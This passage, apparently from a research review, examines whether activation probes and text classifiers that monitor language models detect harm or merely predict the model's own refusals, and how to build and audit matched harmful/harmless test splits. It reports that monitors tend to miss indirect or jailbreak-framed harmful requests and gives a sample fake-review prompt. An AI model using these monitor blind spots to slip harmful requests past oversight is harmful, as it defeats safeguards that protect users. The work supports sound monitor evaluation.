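Pairing each prompt that A refused with each prompt that B refused gives six pairs. With the shared score, A's prompt scores higher in five pairs, so π_AB = 5/6. B's prompt scores higher in the sixth, so π_BA = 1/6 and Π = 0. Any shared score gives Π = 0, because A's refusals are exactly the prompts that B answered, and each pair counts towards either π_AB or π_BA (a tie adds half to each). This is true however well the score predicts refusal in general, and even if one model refuses more often than the other.

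With the separate scores, A's monitor ranks all six pairs in line with A's refusals, so π_AB = 1. B's monitor ranks three of the six in line with B's refusals, so π_BA = 0.5 and Π = 0.5. A perfect record of each model's refusals would give a Π of 1, but real predictions score well below that. Mishra and colleagues used the probability that the model's reply begins with a typical refusal word as a benchmark for a signal that reflects only the model's plan to refuse. This gave a Π of 0.45.

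### What each position tracks

Mishra and colleagues tested models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 ways of reading the activations, including Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and directions fitted to each model's own refusals. The table shows Latent Guard's results on 1,048 prompts from sources outside the training data. Latent Guard normally uses activations from the end of the instruction, and the last column shows the results of applying the same formula at the other position.

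| Measure (median) | End of instruction | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the model's refusals, harmful prompts | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Same, only prompts that other models refuse equally often | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| AUROC for the model's refusals, harmless prompts | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Same, only prompts that other models refuse equally often | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Π over pairs of models | 0.04 | 0.23 |

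At the end of the instruction, the score carries only a little information about the particular model's decision. In 6 of the 15 models, mostly ones that refuse often, it tracked refusals of harmless prompts. Just before the reply, the score clearly follows the model's decision. This supports the distinction Zhao and colleagues drew between the two positions, and it does so with better controls and many more models. The link to refusal just before the reply does not appear until about 40% to 50% of the way through the layers.

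The same pattern held for the other methods on a second set of prompts. Π was between 0.05 and 0.15 at the end of the instruction for all 19 versions, even those fitted to the model's own refusals. For the refusal directions, Π reached 0.44 to 0.48 just before the reply.

A Π near zero doesn't establish that a score reads harm. A probe that reads only topic would also pass the test, because topic and wording cancel out. A tendency to refuse that all the models share would cancel out too. If safety training taught every model to refuse requests that mention explosives, for example, a probe could track that tendency and still have a Π of zero. Each pair of models disagreed on 115 to 317 prompts, so their plans are not identical, but they could still have much in common.

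A high Π could also arise if two models disagree about whether a request is harmful and each refuses according to its own judgment. Scores that reflect those judgments would then follow each model's refusals. The low Π at the end of the instruction makes this explanation less likely, because the models' judgments would have to diverge only after they had processed the whole request.

### Detecting harm in reworded prompts

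A score that is independent of refusal is useful only if it also detects harm. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 2,248 prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. The disguised prompts in both classes came from WildJailbreak. For the last group in the table, a language model changed one or two words in Alpaca instructions to make them sound violent or criminal.

| Prompts | Label | Number | Median refusal rate |
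|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changes, such as slang or misspelling | Harmful | 662 | 65% |
| Persuasive framing | Harmful | 750 | 5% |
| Jailbreak framing | Harmful | 300 | 24% |
| Jailbreak framing | Harmless | 300 | 4% |
| Alarming words | Harmless | 236 | 4% |

The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For a fair comparison, the team set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused. They trained the classifiers below on the same 2,000 examples per class, except Llama Guard 3, which they used as released. The first three read activations at the end of the instruction.

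| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

The word-count classifier ranked the prompts better than Latent Guard. It also beat the original version of Latent Guard, which was trained on 100 examples per class, in every model. The probes outperformed the word-count classifier but only matched classifiers that used sentence embeddings. None of the three methods that use activations at this position clearly beat the model's own refusals.

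Activations had one clear advantage over embeddings, on harmful requests with a persuasive framing. The linear probe's AUROC there was 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings, and the difference was clear in all 15 models. With a threshold set only on the harmless prompts with alarming words, the probe also caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak framings, while the models had refused 4% of them.

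Choosing the threshold on easy prompts can make a monitor look much better than it is. When the team set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 72% of the persuasive and 79% of the jailbreak prompts that the models had answered. This result resembles the original report that the harm signal survives a jailbreak. But the probe also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, so it wasn't very selective for harmful ones.

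The reworded text contains more evidence of harm than these probes use. Jev, a commercial decision model that reads the prompt and a written definition of harm, had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. It costs far more to run than a probe, and its developer hasn't published its size or training data.

### Why the score before the reply catches more

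Moving Latent Guard to the last template token raised its AUROC to 0.779. It then caught a median of 43.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 32.1% for refusal. The typical gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, smaller than the 11.8-point difference between the medians, because the two medians need not come from the same model. Latent Guard was clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

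Mishra and colleagues traced the gain by splitting the harmful prompts into those that the model refused and those that it answered. If the model refuses a share r of them, and the monitor flags a share h_ref of the refused ones and h_ans of the answered ones, then

gain = −r(1 − h_ref) + (1 − r)h_ans

With the median values, the monitor loses 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 points, by missing refused prompts, and gains 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 points, by flagging answered ones. But the team labeled a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a check of 135 harmful prompts that counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in different words. Much of the monitor's gain may therefore consist of refusals the list missed. Some of the gain is real, since three or four of the 12 flagged replies the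 team sampled did comply.

Two further results suggest that the score mainly predicts refusal. Directions built to detect refusal did about as well, catching 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts. Training a linear probe on more harm labels made it worse, whereas more labels should help a probe that reads harm. With 100 examples per class, the probe caught 8.2 points more than refusal did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

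Of the 38 methods, only those with a Π of at least 0.25 had a median gain of more than 3 points over refusal. They are useful as early and fairly sensitive predictors of refusal, but they miss what the model misses and repeat its mistakes. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. On Llama-3-8B, which answered the prompt, only the version of Latent Guard that reads the end of the instruction flagged it. On Gemma-3-12B, which refused, only the version that reads the position before the reply did.

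### Explicit wording as a shared cue

Even a monitor that never reads a model's activations can miss the harmful requests that the model answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that state the same aim indirectly, plainly or bluntly. In eight attempts at each version, Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once, compared with 71 of the plain ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations. The table gives the results for the indirect versions.

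| Monitor | Input | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, end of instruction | Activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe, all tokens | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |

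Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the others. The two probes still had AUROCs above 0.9 against the harmless prompts, so AUROC alone would not have revealed this gap. The text classifiers show the same gap, and Llama Guard 3 has the largest ratio, so a higher hit rate on refused requests isn't enough to show that a probe reads refusal.

Karne attributes the gap to explicitness, or how openly a request states its aim. Blunt wording makes the model more likely to refuse and raises the monitors' scores, so the model and the monitors tend to fail on the same indirect requests. For 344 requests, the model refused a blunt version but answered a softer one. From the blunt version to the softer one, a harm score taken at the end of the instruction fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations (measured on the harmless prompts), and the refusal score before the reply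 fell by 5.7. Karne's explanation fits Mishra and colleagues' result at the end of the instruction, where wording can affect both the score and the refusal without either one causing the other.

An intervention inside Qwen3Guard supports the explanation for at least one text classifier. Karne calculated the average change in its activations from indirect to blunt requests, then added that change to the activations of indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of them, up from 26%. Adding a change calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, while adding a random change of the same size had no effect. Karne did not repeat this on a probe.

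Explicitness is hard to vary on its own. The versions also differed in length, with a median of 46 tokens for the indirect ones, 32 for the blunt ones and 20 for the plain ones. Two annotators checked 100 sets and judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of them, respectively, but their rankings matched the full intended order of explicitness in only 38% and 33%. An indirect request can also leave more room for an innocent purpose, which would make a somewhat lower score reasonable. Even so, two automated graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests.

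Further training reduced the gap in Qwen3Guard, but the result depended on which wordings appeared under each label. When Karne fine-tuned the model on all three versions of harmful requests and on ordinary harmless prompts, it caught 98% of new indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because such wording had appeared in its training data only under the harmful label. When the harmless training prompts also came in all three versions, the false-positive rate fell to 1.1%, and the model still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

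## How to build an adversarial split

If every indirect prompt in Karne's test set had been harmful, the test would have missed the false alarms of the first fine-tuned Qwen3Guard. An adversarial split avoids this by giving harmful and harmless prompts the same topics, framings and sentence forms. The researcher has to plan this balance before writing any prompts, because differences between two finished collections are much harder to remove.

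### Edited test sets before probes

The idea is older than harmfulness probes. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit texts until the label changed. In one task, workers had to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A review of a horror film was therefore still about a horror film after editing, so genre no longer predicted the label across the two versions.

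A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original reviews it had not seen, but only 55.7% of edited ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Linear classifiers showed similar drops. The accuracy of BERT, a larger pretrained language model, dropped less on the reviews, but it fell by more than 30 percentage points on some edited texts in a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

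Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the same kind of edit for testing. Experts, usually a dataset's creators, made small changes to examples from its test set, in most cases so that the right answer changed. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. Besides accuracy, the team reported consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

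They did this for ten datasets. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, a model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited examples, and its consistency was 39.0%. To check whether the edited examples were harder, team members answered questions that others had edited. Their accuracy barely changed on film reviews, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, another reading test, it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's 15-point drop there.

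Schwarz's same-topic pairs follow the same principle, except that a language model drafted both members instead of editing an existing prompt.

### The labeling rule and the topics

The first step is to write a labeling rule based on the requested action. Without one, writers tend to label doubtful cases by how alarming the prompt sounds, so the labels contain the cue that the split should remove. The rule also needs an "uncertain" category for ambiguous requests, as Schwarz's does.

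In the case of fake customer reviews, for example, a request is harmful if it asks for help passing off invented reviews as the opinions of real customers, and harmless if it asks for help detecting, reporting, removing or explaining such reviews. A café owner's request for a sample review that customers can adapt falls between the two, so reviewers would mark it as uncertain and leave it out of the main set.

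The next step is to choose topics and collect equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests for each one, so that topic alone can't predict the label. The topics must be narrow. If a topic is as broad as "fraud", the harmful requests could all be about stolen cards and the harmless ones about tax law. Each topic must also have realistic requests of both kinds, which excludes subjects that hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask about.

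### Framings, lengths and sentence forms

Writers then produce each request in several forms and use every form equally often in both classes. The table shows one pair on fake reviews, first in plain form and then framed as help with a novel.

| Form | Harmful action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Write ten five-star reviews of my café that I can post under invented customers' names. | Write ten warning signs that a rival is posting reviews of my café under invented customers' names. |
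| Framed as fiction | For a novel, write the ten five-star reviews that a café owner posts under invented names. Make each one ready to paste into the review page of my own café. | For a novel, write the ten warning signs by which a café owner spots reviews under invented names. Make the list ready to pin up in the office of my own café. |

All four prompts are commands and mention invented names. The plain ones have 15 and 17 words, and the framed ones have 30 and 32. The fictional framing doesn't change either label, because the last sentence shows what the user will do with the text. Without that sentence, the harmful request would be ambiguous, since a novelist might need the reviews for a novel. Reviewers therefore have to reapply the labeling rule after every rewrite.

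The same pair should also appear as questions, in casual language, and in other framings such as a translation task or a training exercise. Half the prompts in each class should use an alarming word such as "fake" or "fraud". Each topic then includes both disguised harmful prompts and innocent prompts that sound alarming. The plain versions stay in the set because the four-cell comparisons need them.

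Some cues remain in the table, where "five-star" appears only on the harmful side and "warning signs" only on the harmless side. This matters little in a single pair, but if the harmless request on every topic asks for warning signs, a word counter can learn the phrase. Other pairs should use different harmless actions, such as drafting a complaint to the review site or explaining the law, and some harmless requests should mention five-star reviews.

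Length needs an explicit limit. Schwarz accepted only requests of 20 to 38 words in his main set and let the drafting model make up to three corrections to reach that range. Limiting the difference in length within each pair is safer, because one class could still cluster near 20 words and the other near 38.

### Several writers, balanced across the classes

If a person or program writes prompts mostly for one class, a probe can use their writing habits to predict the label. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how strongly two probes respond to the source of a prompt. A probe on an early layer separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.643, but it separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866. A probe on a middle layer scored 0.933 and 0.792 on the same comparisons, so it was also sensitive to source, even though it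 detected harm well.

Data for training and testing monitors often lacks this balance. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of classifiers for another type of language model, all 1,024 harmful prompts come from WildJailbreak, while half of the 1,024 harmless ones come from Alpaca. The prompts are split 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, so the test set has the same difference in sources. David and Fomin used nine benchmarks with malicious prompts but took no harmless prompts from five of them, including WildJailbreak, which contains many.

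Each writer or language model should therefore produce the same number of prompts for every cell. If a model refuses to draft harmful requests on some topic, the researcher should also discard its harmless drafts on that topic. Otherwise, a more permissive model would write most of the harmful class. With several writers, the researcher can also hold back one writer's prompts to test whether a result depends on the style of the others.

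Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors write the edits, because crowd workers may not grasp which distinction the test measures. That advice conflicts with the need for varied writing styles. As a compromise, the researchers can write the rule and a few example pairs for each topic, then use them to train outside writers.

The writers should not see how any probe or model responds to their prompts. If they keep rewriting until a particular probe fails, they select prompts for that probe's weaknesses, and the split exaggerates its errors relative to those of other probes. Gardner and colleagues allow writers to run a model on a few early drafts to learn which kinds of edit are worth the effort, but not during the writing itself.

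### Blind review and a fixed set

People other than the writers should then review every prompt without seeing its intended label or any probe scores. A reviewer who knows a prompt is supposed to be harmful tends to find harm in it, and one who has seen a high score may defer to it. Two rounds of review help. In the first, reviewers see each prompt alone and in random order to check its label. In the second, they see the pairs side by side to check that topic and form match.

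For his main set, Schwarz reviewed two candidates for each of 70 places. He accepted 132 of the 140, marked seven for revision and excluded one. His protocol required separate fields for matching form, missing context and the validity of the pair as a whole, but his review sheet had none of them. A language model later judged all 450 of his pairs twice and found the same topic in 92.9% of its judgments but the same form in only 72.1%. A sheet with those fields might have caught some of the mismatches.

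Having several people review each label is better than having one. In Kaushik and colleagues' second task, three workers checked the label of each edited text. The researchers followed unanimous verdicts, decided the remaining cases themselves, and discarded about 9% of the data. The individual votes are also worth keeping in an adversarial split, because they let readers see whether a probe's errors occur on prompts that reviewers disagreed about.

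Reviewers may be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a check that uses pairs of prompts. If two prompts make the same request in different words, a reviewer who rates their harm very differently is probably responding to the wording. If one prompt is clearly more harmful than the other, a reviewer who rates it more than 15 points lower is not applying a coherent standard. A researcher can include a few pairs of both kinds among the prompts to find reviewers who respond to surface features or have stopped paying attention.

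If the reviewers reject one member of a pair, its partner and all rewrites of either one have to be removed too, or the classes will no longer match.

After the review and before any probe runs on the set, the researcher finalizes the prompts and labels, publishes a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and writes down what result would count as success or failure. Later corrections are risky because people usually look for labeling errors among the prompts that a probe got wrong. Relabeling those prompts can only raise the score, since wrong labels that agree with the probe go unchecked. A fair correction covers all prompts, or a random sample of them, and again hides the scores from the people checking the labels.

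### Keeping rewrites together

If the split also supplies training data, related prompts must all go in either the training set or the test set. In WildJailbreak, for example, the disguised prompts are rewrites of the plain ones, so a random division could put versions of the same request in both sets. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists 161,434 disguised prompts for 100,100 plain ones, or about 1.6 rewrites per request.

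Suppose a researcher pools the four cells and randomly assigns 80% of the prompts to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. The plain original of a disguised test prompt then has an 80% chance of being in the training data. If the same request has a second rewrite, the chance that the original or the second rewrite is in the training data is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Because rewriting a prompt keeps its label, a classifier can label the test prompt correctly by its resemblance to a training prompt, so the test would partly measure how well the classifier memorized particular requests.

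*Safety Beyond the Interface* uses only the two plain cells of WildJailbreak, about 100,000 prompts, split 80/10/10, so its F1 score of 99.1% doesn't depend on leakage between originals and their disguised versions. Similar plain requests could still fall on both sides of the split, because the study divides individual prompts rather than groups of related ones.

The risk is greater when researchers train on plain prompts and test on disguised ones. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trains a classifier on 30,000 plain and 6,000 disguised WildJailbreak prompts, then tests it on other disguised prompts. A random draw of 30,000 plain prompts would include the originals of about 30% of the disguised test prompts. Researchers who use this design need to trace each test prompt to its original and remove any overlap with the training set.

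The two members of a same-topic pair also belong on the same side of the split. Their labels are opposite, so a probe that learned "requests about café reviews are harmful" from one member will tend to misclassify the other. Separating pairs can therefore make a probe look worse than it is, and can even push its AUROC below 0.5, whereas leaked rewrites make it look better.

The simplest safeguard is to give each pair a family number that covers both requests and all their rewrites, and to assign whole families to training or testing. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) does something similar for AI agents. It divides its data into five parts and keeps all records of one task, from every step and experimental condition, in the same part. Researchers also have to keep families together when they choose a layer, a penalty or a threshold.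 Otherwise, the leak affects the choice of probe even when the final test is clean.

### Training on the split

Training a probe on part of the split and testing it on the rest, as Schwarz did with the retrained probes, shows only whether the activations contain some signal that separates these particular classes, not what an existing probe reads. That signal may be a habit of the writers that the review didn't catch.

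Edited data has its own patterns. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a network only on edited reviews, it correctly classified 89.1% of new edited reviews but 62.5% of originals. Training on both kinds raised the figures to 92.0% and 81.7%, which suggested that adding edited texts to the training data might be a general way to stop models from relying on shortcuts.

Later studies were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on edited examples helped no more than training on the same amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples. Improvement was associated with a greater variety of word sequences. The study still recommends edited data for testing.

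Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the disappointing results to a lack of variety in the edits. The features that editors change are relevant to the label, but a model may ignore other relevant features that the editors left alone. In a harmfulness split, for example, writers might always make a harmful request harmless by replacing "write" with "detect". A probe trained on these pairs could learn the two verbs and never learn that the target or a stated authorization can also decide the label. Joshi and He also found that edited data can strengthen existing misleading correlations. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the narrow focus on edited features myopia and tries to correct it with extra constraints during training.

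Writers can reduce this problem by varying how the prompts in each pair differ. Some pairs should differ in the action, others in the target, the stated permission or the evident use. If researchers record the type of change for each pair, they can also report errors by type, which Gardner and colleagues recommend planning from the start.

A researcher who trains on a split needs a fresh test set with new topics and framings, written by other people. Schwarz's retrained probes did well on two further sets of pairs, but the same reviewer had selected those pairs under the same rules. A split also becomes a kind of training data when researchers use it to choose between probes. Suppose they try 20 equally good probes on 70 prompts per class, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.0375. The highest measured AUROC would then be about 0.07 too high.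 In practice, the errors are partly shared because all the probes are tested on the same prompts, so the bias is smaller but still present.

### How many prompts

The size of the split determines how precisely it can measure an AUROC. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation for the standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless prompts,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

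where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random harmful prompts both outscore one random harmless prompt, and Q₂ the probability that one harmful prompt outscores two harmless ones.

For an AUROC of 0.8, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 70 prompts in each class, the standard error is 0.0375, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.07, in each direction.

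| Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | ±0.074 |
| 200 | 200 | ±0.043 |
| 500 | 500 | ±0.027 |
| 2,000 | 210 | ±0.025 |
| 1,105 | 1,105 | ±0.018 |

A set with 70 prompts per class can show that a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 is better than chance and far from perfect, but it can't reliably distinguish that probe from one with an AUROC of 0.85. The last two rows have the same total number of prompts. The uneven division, the one in WildJailbreak's test set, wastes much of the effort because the smaller class limits the precision.

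The smaller class matters even more for error rates. *CT0* (2026) describes a security model with a fast screening classifier. At one threshold on WildJailbreak's test set, this classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. The hit rate has a 95% interval of about 1.4 percentage points either way. But the test set has only 210 harmless prompts, of which the classifier flagged 14, so the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 4% to 11%.

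A result of zero false alarms also leaves room for error. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

f = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With 250 prompts, f is about 1.5%. Three of Schwarz's probes flagged none of the 250 safe XSTest questions, but they could still raise 15,000 false alarms per million similar requests. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,700 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Results for single topics are even less certain, because each category in Schwarz's main set has only seven harmless requests. Even if a probe flags all seven, its true false-alarm rate for that category could be as low as 59%.

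These formulas assume the prompts are independent, but paired and rewritten prompts are not. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole pairs. They draw 70 pairs at random from the original 70, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all, and then calculate the AUROC of the drawn set. Schwarz repeated this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

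The interval for his Llama probe, which has an AUROC of 0.701, runs from 0.648 to 0.761. The Hanley-McNeil formula would give a wider interval, about 0.615 to 0.787. Two prompts on the same topic tend to score high or low together, so replacing one topic with another shifts the scores of both classes in the same direction. This changes their ranking less than replacing independent prompts would.

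For hit rates and false-alarm rates, ignoring the relation between prompts has the opposite effect and makes the interval too narrow. Suppose a class contains 500 prompts, made by rewriting 50 requests in ten ways each, and a probe's decisions on two rewrites of the same request have a correlation of ρ. The number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of prompts and m the number of rewrites per request. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 prompts are worth only about 91. Researchers should therefore resample whole families, and spend extra effort on new requests before adding more rewrites of old ones.

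### The cost of tight matching

Matched prompts take time to write. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edited example for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about five minutes per film review, and payments for the whole study came to $10,778. A harmfulness split probably takes more work per prompt, since writers have to change the action while keeping the topic, length and framing, and reviewers have to check every version.

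The prompts can also become unnatural. Few people would ask for warning signs "by which a café owner spots reviews under invented names", a phrase included only to match the other prompt in the pair. If a probe fails on such a prompt, the odd wording may be the cause. Edited training data can have a similar problem. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They let a language model rewrite film reviews more freely while keeping them close to the original. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification and in some settings worked better than training on hand-edited reviews.

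A split can contain both tightly matched and looser pairs. The tightly matched pairs give the clearest evidence about what a probe responds to. Writers phrase the requests in the looser pairs as real users would, so these pairs show whether the result depends on stilted wording.

Tight matching also makes the two classes closer in meaning, so people disagree more about the labels. When the language model in Schwarz's check labeled each request on its own, it agreed with him on 97.3% of the harmful requests but only 91.1% of the harmless ones. Many harmless requests about dangerous subjects seem acceptable only if the reader believes the stated purpose. Dropping every disputed prompt would leave the easier cases and raise the score, so it is better to report results with and without them.

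Finally, a matched split doesn't resemble real traffic. Half of its prompts are harmful, and nearly all its harmless ones touch on a sensitive subject. If harmful requests are rare in real traffic, most of a monitor's flags there can be false even if nearly all its flags on the split are correct. Its error rates will probably differ too, since most real requests are about ordinary subjects. Measuring how often a monitor would wrongly flag real requests takes a separate sample of real conversations.

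Other researchers can check the matching only if they can read the prompts, but some harmful requests are too dangerous to release, and published prompts may end up in the training data of later models and monitors. Schwarz withholds the text and releases each prompt's score, label and pair number. Readers can use these to recalculate his AUROCs and error rates, but they can't check whether paired requests share a topic.

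## How to audit a split and read the result

Anyone who can read the prompts in a finished split can check whether its harmful and harmless classes still differ in something besides harm. Most of the checks need no language model and take only minutes. The others test the probe, its layer and the labels.

### Text-only baselines, trained twice

A text-only baseline shows how well a classifier can do on the split from words alone. Researchers should train one version on the same ordinary prompts as the probe and test it on the split without retraining. They should train a second version on part of the split and test it on the rest, keeping both members of each pair and all their rewrites in the same part.

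The transferred baseline shows whether verbal cues from the ordinary data still predict harm on the split, but it can't detect cues that are new to the split. If the harmless request on every topic asks for "warning signs", for example, only a baseline trained on the split can learn that the phrase marks harmless requests. Schwarz's pairs contain cues of this kind, since a word-count baseline ranked them close to chance after transfer but very well after training on pair labels.

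| Transferred baseline | Baseline trained on the split | What this means for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither version found a verbal clue that could help a probe |
| Near 0.5 | High | The split has clues of its own, which can inflate the score of a probe trained on it |
| High | High | A cue from the ordinary data survives in the split, so even a transferred probe could use it |
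| Well below 0.5 | High | The split reverses a cue, for example because alarming words are commoner in its harmless prompts, so a transferred probe that reads words would also score below 0.5 |

A weak baseline makes a probe look good, so the baseline needs at least as many labeled examples as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. A classifier built on sentence embeddings is a useful second baseline, because a word-count classifier can't recognise synonyms that were absent from its training data.

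*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats two baselines. One always predicts the more common class, and the other predicts from the prompt's text alone or from the text plus a category that people assigned to the prompt. This suggests checking a harmfulness split with a classifier that is given only each prompt's topic label. It should score exactly 0.5 if every topic has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Any other score means that exclusions during the review have made those numbers unequal.

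### Length, opening words and missing text

Word-count classifiers often rescale each prompt's counts, which removes most of the information about its length, so a separate length-only baseline is worth running. It needs no training because the prompt's length is the score.

Even a benchmark with matched topics can fail this check. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same theme. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. Ranking the prompts by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654, so a probe that scored 0.65 on this benchmark would have done no better than prompt length. Token counts also need checking, because some rewrites change the number of tokens much more than the number of characters.

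A first-word classifier looks only at how a prompt opens. It learns how often each opening word occurs under each label, so it detects a split in which harmful requests tend to begin with "write" and harmless ones with "how". If a share p₁ of harmful prompts and a share p₀ of harmless ones begin with a given word, a rule that looks for this word has

AUROC = ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2

For example, if 60% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones begin with "write", the AUROC is 0.65. The same formula applies to any yes-or-no feature, such as a final question mark. A low score on one of these baselines rules out only the feature it uses.

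Some probes read only the beginning of a long prompt. Schwarz's main probes, for example, read only the first 64 tokens. In a separate test on 151 pairs, he put a space between the characters of every request, which pushed all of them past this limit. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732, and 12 pairs tied. The model, given the complete requests, still chose the more harmful one in 297 of 302 trials. Schwarz points out that the test can't separate the effect of the spacing from that of the missing text. An auditor should check how many prompts exceed the probe's limit and whether the part that decides the label lies beyond it. This is especially important for jailbreak framings, which can run to well over 100 tokens before the request is complete.

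### Scoring two harmless collections against each other

To test whether a probe responds to something other than harm, a researcher can compare its scores on two collections of harmless prompts. A probe that responds only to harm should have an AUROC near 0.5 on these prompts. An AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction shows that the probe responds to some other difference between the collections.

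The two probes in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* both fail this test. The early-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.866 when separating two harmless collections but only 0.643 when separating harmful from harmless prompts. The middle-layer probe had 0.792 and 0.933. The formula from the two-cue model, AUROC = Φ(gap / √2), converts these figures to gaps in standard deviations if the scores are roughly normal with similar spreads. For the early-layer probe, the gap is about 0.5 between harmful and harmless prompts and about 1.6 between the two harmless collections, so a change of collection shifts its scores about three times as much as a change of label. For the middle-layer probe, the gaps are 2.1 and 1.2. It separates harm much better, but a change of collection still shifts its scores more than half as much as a change of label, so a threshold that suits one collection may fail on the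 other.

The study describes the early-layer probe as substantially a topic detector. "Collection detector" would be a safer description, because two collections can also differ in length, style and sentence form. They may also differ in how close their prompts come to harm, so even a probe that detects harm could reasonably score innocent questions about poisons above recipes.

The test is more specific inside a well-built split, where researchers can compare harmless prompts that differ in just one recorded property, such as who wrote them or whether they are commands or questions. If the probe separates two writers' prompts, differences in style are affecting its scores. With the writers balanced across the classes, this adds noise but doesn't systematically favour either label.

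### Random labels

An older check asks whether a probe could have learned its task by memorising the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict grammatical properties of words, such as parts of speech. For comparison, they created control tasks by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on new sentences in such a task only by remembering which label belongs to which word. They defined

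selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. A flexible probe can therefore be accurate partly because it memorises well.

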